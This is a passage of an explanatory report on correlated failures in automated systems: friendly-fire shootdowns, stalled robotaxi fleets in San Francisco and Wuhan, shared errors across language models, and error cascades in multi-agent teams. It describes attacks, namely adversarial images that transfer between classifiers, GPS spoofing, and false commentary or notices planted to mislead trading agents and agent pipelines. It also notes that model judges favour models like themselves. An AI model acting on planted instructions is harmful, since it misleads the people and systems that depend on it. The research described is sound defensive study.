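It is well established that friendly fire brought down the jets. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that data compiled by the US Congress's research service list them as friendly-fire losses. The evidence for the Kuwaiti pilot's role comes from anonymous sources and an outsider's inference. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Public reports do not establish whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

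On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An anonymous official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. It was unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation was continuing, and the military had not explained why the other aircraft fired.

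None of these reports attributes either incident to AI. If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15Es, then friendly fire destroyed several aircraft without an automated ground battery. Fear of attack, poor identification and crowded skies made friendly fire a danger long before the Patriot. Automation makes engagements faster and can repeat the same mistake at many sites, but an investigator still has to show that it did so in a particular case.

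### If many batteries shared a learned classifier

The US military is trying to put AI into weapons quickly. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, quotes the Secretary of War's call for adoption at "wartime speed" and asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. None of the shootdowns above is known to have involved a learned classifier, so the likely effects of using one can only be inferred.

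The Patriots of 2003 could already share a flaw because their software was similar, but one in a learned classifier would be harder to find. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could examine the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. A learned classifier has no written criteria to examine, so investigators would have to test it on many kinds of flight to discover which ones it got wrong. They could easily miss a rare combination, such as one type of aircraft descending steeply with a dead transponder.

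Agreement between batteries would also be weaker evidence than it seemed, as in a vote among sensors with shared errors. If each of two batteries mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft, a headquarters that wrongly assumed their errors were independent could underestimate the chance of a double mistake by a factor of up to 100. Batteries that saw the aircraft from different angles would probably share fewer errors.

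Batteries using a learned classifier might still shoot down fewer friendly aircraft overall. If the classifier made a tenth as many errors as the Patriots did in 2003, the expected number of shootdowns in 41,000 similar sorties would fall from 2 to 0.2. But that average would be the same whether the remaining errors were scattered or concentrated on one type of aircraft. If they were concentrated, several batteries might fire at the same flight, or at one aircraft after another on the same route, before anyone intervened. A mistaken launch might also trigger a response from an enemy's automated forces.

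A single software update could correct or introduce an error at every battery on the same day. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it. But an update could change which aircraft the classifier misidentifies, so that experienced crews doubt the wrong labels.

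## What happens when a fleet of driverless cars fails together?

The driverless taxis already on public streets have cameras and other sensors, software that has learned to recognise signals, vehicles and people, and effectors that steer and brake. An operator installs the same software in hundreds or thousands of cars and connects them to one support centre. Many cars in one such fleet stopped in traffic on a single evening in San Francisco in December 2025, and the same happened in Wuhan, China, in March 2026.

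### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation contributed to a blackout across about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent some time in the blackout area.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to *remote assistance* staff, who confirm whether it is safe to go. They don't steer the car, and its software can reject their advice, but the car waits at the junction until someone answers, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's transport regulator. The timeline below combines that filing with the city's response, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

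| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
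| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city's reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak. |

Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not clear the junctions. The city recorded 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because city staff were too busy to record every incident.

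Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

Waymo reported in its first account of the evening, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. But the long stops came close enough together to obstruct the city.

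Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo instead attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. Only Waymo has the internal records that could settle this, but its account fits the city's timings.

The common cause was a single blackout combined with a rule, chosen by Waymo's staff, that the cars should ask for confirmation and wait. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Nothing published suggests that the learned models all misread the dark traffic signals. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, called the result an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

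### Why the help desk fell behind

A simple queue with invented numbers shows how a well-staffed help desk can fail within minutes. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes one agent a minute to answer. The cars then send an average of 600/120 = 5 requests a minute. The company employs ten agents, twice as many as the average demand requires.

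If requests are independent, standard queueing formulas predict that only about 4% of cars will wait for a free agent, and that the average wait will be less than a second. The chance of 30 or more requests in any one minute is about 3 in 100 trillion. A manager planning on this basis would see no reason to hire more staff.

Now suppose that a blackout makes every moving car ask once every 20 minutes. The cars send 600/20 = 30 requests a minute, the agents answer ten, and the backlog initially grows by 20 cars a minute. Growth slows only because a waiting car sends no new requests. About 250 cars are standing still after 20 minutes and 380 after an hour. The queue settles when the cars still driving send exactly ten requests a minute:

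- cars driving: 10 × 20 = 200
- cars standing still: 600 − 200 = 400
- time each car stands still: 400/10 = 40 minutes.

The company could prevent this by having about 30 agents ready, or by letting the cars cross three out of four dark signals without contacting an agent. The second option would reduce demand to 7.5 requests a minute, which ten agents can handle. But if the company waited an hour to make the change, and the cars already in the queue still needed answers, the backlog would take roughly another 80 minutes to clear.

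Nobody outside Waymo can run this calculation with the real numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. But seven driverless-vehicle companies all refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff how often their vehicles needed help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stuck robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent helps the second car in a line first, that car still cannot move and may need help again later. Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

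The surge also slowed the telephone line that police, firefighters and ambulance crews use to have a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The cars' requests and the emergency crews' calls went through nominally separate channels, but both became overloaded when the cars got stuck.

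### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The technology company Baidu had its largest Chinese fleet of Apollo Go driverless taxis in Wuhan, with more than 1,000 cars. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, the cars began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways, according to TechNode (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, so about a tenth of the fleet may have stopped. Baidu has not explained why the other cars did not stop.

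Some passengers stayed in their cars for almost two hours. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars, though police reported no injuries.

The next morning, Wuhan's police gave a preliminary explanation, a "system failure", without saying which system had failed. This appears to be the only official explanation. A city transport official promised on 2 April to publish the results of an investigation, but in September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

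Several unofficial accounts attribute the failure to the connection between the cars and Baidu's computers. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped as a precaution, but it cites no investigation. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but so would a faulty software update or a server that sent bad data.

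#### The regulators' response

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars in April, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not verify this at the time. The freeze reportedly barred companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that it ended in July.

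A proposed national standard, which its drafters finished on 16 June, deals more directly with the suspected fault. It allows remote assistance but forbids a car to depend on it for driving, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. If the connection fails, the car must reach a safe state using its own computers, for example by making a safe stop. But if the unofficial accounts are right, the cars in Wuhan responded to the lost connection by stopping on their own. In that case, the standard would help only if it also governs where a car may stop.

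Apollo Go's status in Wuhan is still unclear. Users reported successful rides in some suburbs in August, but in November local authorities said the cars were being road-tested in one district before a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

### When stopping is no longer safe

A *minimal risk condition* is the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. When only one car fails, stopping is usually sensible because a stationary car cannot run anyone over, other drivers can often go round it, and a support worker or tow truck can attend to it promptly.

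These advantages shrink as more cars stop. Suppose a district has 500 junctions and an ambulance's route crosses ten of them. If one car blocks a random junction, the ambulance has a 98% chance of a clear route. If 100 cars each block a different random junction, a fifth of the junctions are closed, and the chance falls to about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. These invented figures overstate the danger because the ambulance could take detours, but the detours would also fill with other traffic.

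Recovery slows down too. If two towing crews each need half an hour per car, removing 100 cars takes them 25 hours. The stopped cars may also delay the tow trucks. A car's stop is thus safe only while other cars keep moving, just as a trading firm's pause in the flash crash was harmless only while other firms kept buying.

Where a car stops also matters. Zhu argued that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. Several American companies told Senator Markey's staff that their vehicles usually do this if they cannot reach an operator in time. The Senate report notes that this assumes a car can get off the road without help, which may not be true in the situation that confused it. In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo's cars waited at junctions for answers. A fallback that starts only when the connection is lost would not help a car that is still connected but waiting for an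 answer.

Smith wants the engineering standard that defines the minimal risk condition to set minimum requirements for it. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not qualify as *level 4*, the category for cars that need no human to take over within their permitted area and conditions. Under that reading, a company could not call a stop safe just because the car did not hit anything.

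### One car or one system?

More broadly, Smith criticizes operators for treating each car as independent when they should manage the fleet as one system. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the blackout was a rare "edge case", since California often loses power. San Francisco's agencies worry most about an earthquake, which could cut power and communications while fires burn and evacuees fill the streets. They asked state regulators to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in joint exercises.

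Waymo told the regulator that new rules were unnecessary because it had already made improvements. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company could "now communicate to the fleet", so that cars at dark signals need not contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also apologised at the hearing and described a new system for ranking urgent problems. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff.

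These changes partly reflect Smith's point, since they use information about the whole fleet to guide each car. They also shorten the queue by reducing requests, which works faster than finding more agents. But the blackout marker is a new shared input, so if staff mark the wrong area, every car there receives the same wrong information, though each car's own cameras should limit the harm.

The city has the stronger case on emergency planning. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. Waymo therefore had warning of the hotline's problems, but voluntary improvement had not fixed them by December.

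Later in 2026, heavy traffic and flooding caused trouble without a blackout. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused jams on 18 November when they could not get through flooded streets.

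Waymo acted earlier in the flood than in the blackout. It tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck in any hazard the company can see coming, whereas a blackout marker helps only with dark signals. An earthquake would leave no time to take cars off the road.

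## Do AI models make the same mistakes and pass them on?

Many driverless cars stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan, but nobody has shown that their learned models misread the same scene. Researchers can test for shared mistakes more directly by asking many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. Most of these tests use *large language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text.

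### The cost of deciding alike

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can leave society worse off even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. This is because everyone who uses it makes the same errors.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms can each hire a quarter of all applicants. Each firm's AI agent can read either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one reads letters instead, the figure rises to 73%, because a good applicant with a misleading CV still has a chance at the firm that reads letters.

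The loss is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on it in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture is not a grave risk there. But both results concern average outcomes, and in a power grid or an air defence network, the damage also depends on how many parts fail at once.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second public leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

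Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two of average accuracy. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

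*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement on a more specialised test, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Two accurate models often match because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. *Error consistency* measures how much of the remaining 18% any two models with that accuracy also match on. If they match on 91% of questions in total, their score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made this measure stricter by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

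Models are less useful for checking each other when they make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the work of other models, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the study controlled for accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of sensors, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be likely if their errors were independent.

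Copies of a single model add even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its errors typically correlated at about 0.9, so 30 copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Removing questions with suspect answers in the answer key changed the error that models shared by only about 5%, which suggests that mistakes in the key were not the main cause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore warn engineers not to multiply the failure rates of agents that run on the same model.

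### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Models could also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting each question in the other half right. Each model is then 75% accurate, and both are wrong on 12.5% of the questions. That is twice the rate their accuracy alone would suggest (0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%), even though the models are unrelated.

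*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and estimated each question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty substantially reduced the excess correlation between models, and made it slightly negative for some pairs. But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the calculation treats the questions they miss as hard, and the blind spot disappears from the results. When the paper analysed only OpenAI's models, they did not seem correlated at all. The correlation appeared when the comparison included other companies' models.

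The leaderboards show that models fail together far more often than their accuracy alone would predict, but not why. A majority vote fails whatever the reason, so the reason matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A different model might correct a shared blind spot but would not help with a radar picture too blurred for any model to read.

### Trading on the same errors

Shared errors become more dangerous when models act on them at the same time. Telling the models to act differently from one another only partly solves this problem. Ballestero and colleagues asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Pairs of identical language models gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

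Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this kind of similarity affects a market. First they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Any trader should buy an asset worth $120 when its price is $100, so if all the models buy it, their agreement is not evidence of a shared flaw. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and measured how strongly the remaining behaviour of each pair of models correlated.

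This correlation rose with the models' general capability, which explained roughly half of the variation among the 21 pairs. Whether the two models came from the same provider had no significant effect. Averaging the models' decisions could not reduce the variance of the leftover behaviour below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. At that level of correlation, averaging any number of models reduces the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones would.

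The finding about providers seems to conflict with that of Kim, Garg and colleagues, but the smaller study could easily have missed an effect. Its list of models includes two from each of four providers, so at most four of the 21 pairs shared a provider. The result for capability also deserves some caution, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations.

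#### The simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were agents running on one language model, and the rest were *noise traders*, programs that bought and sold at random. The researchers measured the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value.

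As language models replaced noise traders, the tracking error fell steadily. It was lowest with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, at about $1.33 when the model made up the whole market, and highest with Anthropic's more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about $2.10. The difference came from how aggressively each model traded on the gap between the price and the true value. Since all the agents had fairly accurate estimates of the true value, acting alike helped them correct the price.

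In each round of the last experiment, every agent received commentary made up of the same eight false claims that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The tracking error now rose with the share of language models, and when they made up the whole market, it reached five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42–68% of the agents' orders, depending on the model, pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary. Sarao's fake orders in 2010 also reached many trading programs at once, but they distorted only the apparent supply, whereas this commentary targeted the agents' estimate of value.

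The experiment shows what a shared false input can do, but gives little evidence of how likely such an event is. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents followed instructions. The simulation had one asset and three models, and the researchers ran each condition with false commentary only three times, using different random numbers each time. Each market contained only one kind of language model, so the market results do not test the idea in the paper's title, that markets become riskier as different models become more capable and more alike.

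### Shared errors in perception

Image classifiers resemble the sensors and decision nodes of a physical network more than language models do, and their errors also overlap. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who developed the error consistency measure in 2020, found that image-recognition networks with quite different designs misclassified many of the same images. The networks' mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. A human supervisor with time to check may therefore catch errors that a second network would miss.

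Someone can also cause shared errors deliberately with an *adversarial input*, which is altered slightly so that a model misreads it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that many images altered to fool one network also fooled others that had a different design or were trained on different images. Because of this *transfer*, an attacker does not need access to the target model. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later trained their own substitute model, altered images of handwritten digits to fool it, and tried the images on classifiers built with Amazon's and Google's online services. The Amazon classifier misread 96% of them and the Google classifier misread 89%.

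Two classifiers can misread the same image and give it different wrong labels. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that an image designed to make one network give a particular wrong label rarely made another network give that label, unless they had designed it against several networks at once. In a network with several decision nodes, if one air defence site labels an airliner a missile and another labels it a bird, the disagreement can alert the operators, but they get no such warning if both sites label it a missile. Altered images also fool classifiers less reliably outside the laboratory, where distance, viewing angle and light change.

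Satellite navigation can mislead many sensors at once, even when no learned model is involved. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, so their signals are very faint on the ground. *Jamming* drowns them in noise, and *spoofing* replaces them with false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. In June 2017, navigation systems on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport. A second receiver on each ship would probably have shown the same wrong position, because it would have picked up the same false signals.

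Jamming is usually easier to detect, since the receiver loses its position altogether. But if every vehicle in a fleet stops when it loses its position, a single jammer could stop all those within its range. Interference can also affect electricity grids and telephone networks, which use satellite signals to synchronise their clocks.

### How a mistake travels through a team of agents

A wrong reading does more damage if other parts of the system accept it. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in AI agents, cites a case in which an image detector misidentified a tomato as an apple. The planning program then carried out the wrong task, and no part of the system reported a failure.

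*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs by AI agents to their origins. The median error passed through five recorded steps before its effects became visible. Most often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one collection of runs, made-up facts became visible after a median of five steps, and misread observations after 8.5. The second figure rests on only ten cases. If it holds up, faulty readings in sensor networks may also take longer to detect, since a misread observation is their closest equivalent.

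#### Can later agents correct a faulty plan?

In many teams of AI agents, one agent first writes a plan for the others. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that the vast majority of failures that a team could not recover from began with a flawed plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the weakest planner tested, introduced an error in 11% of cases on one set of questions, 29% on another and 40% on the hardest.

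Better models make fewer faulty plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans out of 200, GPT-4o-mini produced 28, and the newer GPT-5-mini produced 5. Fewer faulty plans leave less for the later agents to correct, but these figures do not measure how well those agents correct them.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer. In the mathematical model they fitted to the spread, an agent that had accepted the error had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round.

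That is probably a pessimistic estimate, because the notice was plausible and remained in the first agent's instructions. Agents do better when they can check each other's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis (31.4%), where the answers were structured numbers and therefore easier to verify.

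Later agents can also abandon a correct answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave agents enough evidence to answer a question, then added a wrong message from another agent. Up to 32% of the answers that were right without the message became wrong with it. In 94% of the cases the researchers examined, the agent adopted the sender's specific mistake, so comparing the two answers would have shown agreement.

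Such counts depend on careful scoring. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that counted errors against agents that had only reported them in a teammate's work. This makes mistakes seem to spread even when an agent has caught them. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding messages that explicitly rejected the false notice.

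### Which arrangement contains errors best?

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a program combines their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate directly with each other. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

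The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, task and model. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work, programming and planning in Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget.

| Arrangement | "Error amplification" | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63% |
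| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 55% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 54% |

Kim, Gu and colleagues define the figure of 17.2 as the extra work that results from coordination failures, which they estimated from records of the agents' activity. It does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. The definition is puzzling, because independent agents do not coordinate and the study recorded no coordination failures among them. The share of tasks failed is a better guide. By that measure, independent teams clearly did worst, and the other arrangements were almost level with each other.

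The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, but 50% lower in Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before.

#### Why the results conflict

Centralised teams had the lowest error amplification in that study, but they also produced some of the worst results in Xie and colleagues' tests. The difference is where the error starts. When Xie and colleagues planted the false notice in the central agent, no other agent stopped it, and it spread to the whole team in both centralised frameworks they tested. When they planted it in a worker, the central agent usually stopped it, and the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

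Suppose a team has one central agent and five workers, and an error is equally likely to start in any of them. If we use the lower of the two rates for workers, the average infection rate is (100 + 5 × 10)/6 = 25%. If half of all errors start in the central agent, the average rises to 55%. In the decentralised teams of Xie and colleagues, a single planted error eventually reached about 98% of the agents. On these figures, a centralised team contains errors better unless nearly all of them start in the central agent.

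Decentralised teams did so badly because each agent received the error from several others. In the fitted model, a message from one agent that had accepted the error had a 37% chance of convincing its reader. If four such agents each send a message, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. In a team of five, the first agent to accept the error convinces on average 4 × 0.37, or about 1.5, others in the next round, so the error grows like a cascade with λ above 1. With the measured 2.5% chance of recovery per round, the error would die out only if each message had less than about a 0.6% chance of convincing its reader.

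The decentralised teams studied by Kim, Gu and colleagues nevertheless failed slightly fewer tasks than any other arrangement. Their agents debated ordinary mistakes that another agent could often check, whereas the agents that received the planted notice had little to check it against. Direct contact spreads both errors and corrections, and which has more effect depends on how easily the agents can tell them apart.

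A weakness of a chain, in which each agent builds on the work of the last, is that no agent compares alternatives. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a chain accumulated about 1.8 times as much error as a centralised team and 1.7 times as much as a decentralised one. The paper's theory predicted a ratio of 2, assuming that the teams average the outputs of four agents with independent errors at each step. The lower measured ratios may be due to chance, but a correlation of only about 0.1 between the agents' errors would also explain them.

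#### Shared memory and sparse links

Agents can also communicate through a *blackboard*, a shared record that all of them read and update. Neither Kim, Gu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends a blackboard for investigations where one discovery should redirect all the agents. By the same logic, one false entry could mislead them all, though a correction would also reach them all. The guide cites an experiment that inserted faults into three kinds of team, but does not call any arrangement best for every task.

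One compromise is to limit the number of links between agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites studies in which teams with moderately sparse communication did best, because useful information still spread but fewer errors did. The paper also points out that adding agents does not necessarily add redundancy. If ten agents each do a different part of a job and each is right 95% of the time, the whole job is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

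### From text to sensors and effectors

None of these experiments on teams used physical sensors or effectors. Kim, Gu and colleagues list robots among the settings that still need testing. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) limit their analysis to agents based on language models and do not claim that it applies to other kinds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a hypothetical scenario in which agents that trade electricity all buy or sell together.

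Text-based tests could overstate the problem for physical networks in some respects. Every model in a leaderboard test receives the same words, whereas two cameras or radars usually see an object from different positions. Physical measurements are also easier to check. A program can reject a reading that shows an aircraft moving 10 km in a second, but it has no similar rule for rejecting a plausible false sentence.

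In other respects, the tests could understate the danger. Teams of language agents usually take turns, and the task pauses until they act. The Spanish grid collapsed in less than a minute and a half, which would leave little time for a debate. Many of the tests also end when the agents give an answer, whereas an effector changes what the sensors measure next. The programming and Minecraft tasks of Kim, Gu and colleagues included such feedback, but only within one team's task. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, every agent's orders moved a price that all the others saw, and a shared false input did severe damage.

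The arithmetic of correlated errors applies to any kind of sensor or model, but the measured correlations are specific to the models tested. A company that runs driverless cars cannot assume that the 0.39 rate of shared errors found in nine language models also holds for its vision models. It would have to test its own models together, in fog, glare and power cuts as well as in good conditions.

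## Do redundancy and diversity protect against correlated errors?

Designers of safety-critical systems usually install several parts to do the same job and compare the results, hoping that most will be right. Engineers call the extra parts *redundancy* and deliberate differences between them *diversity*. If parts tend to be wrong at the same time, as many AI models do, the benefit of adding more depends on how they differ from the ones already there.

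The designer of the imaginary air defence site could back up its radar in three ways.

| Design | Example | Error it can catch | Error that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one part | Three identical radars | One radar breaks down | A software flaw in that type of radar |
| Different parts for the same job | Radars from three manufacturers | A flaw in one manufacturer's software | Heavy rain that blurs every radar's picture |
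| Different kinds of measurement | A radar, a heat-sensing camera and a radio query to the aircraft | A false aircraft that appears only on radar | A bad rule for combining the readings |

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had both a radar and a radio query, but its software treated the lack of a transponder reply as further evidence that the radar track was hostile.

### Programs written by separate teams

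In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write the same program. The versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's wing flaps and some Swedish railway signals used a two-version form. Supporters of the method hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests.

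Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail together in about 126 tests if their failures were independent. Two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight programs failed.

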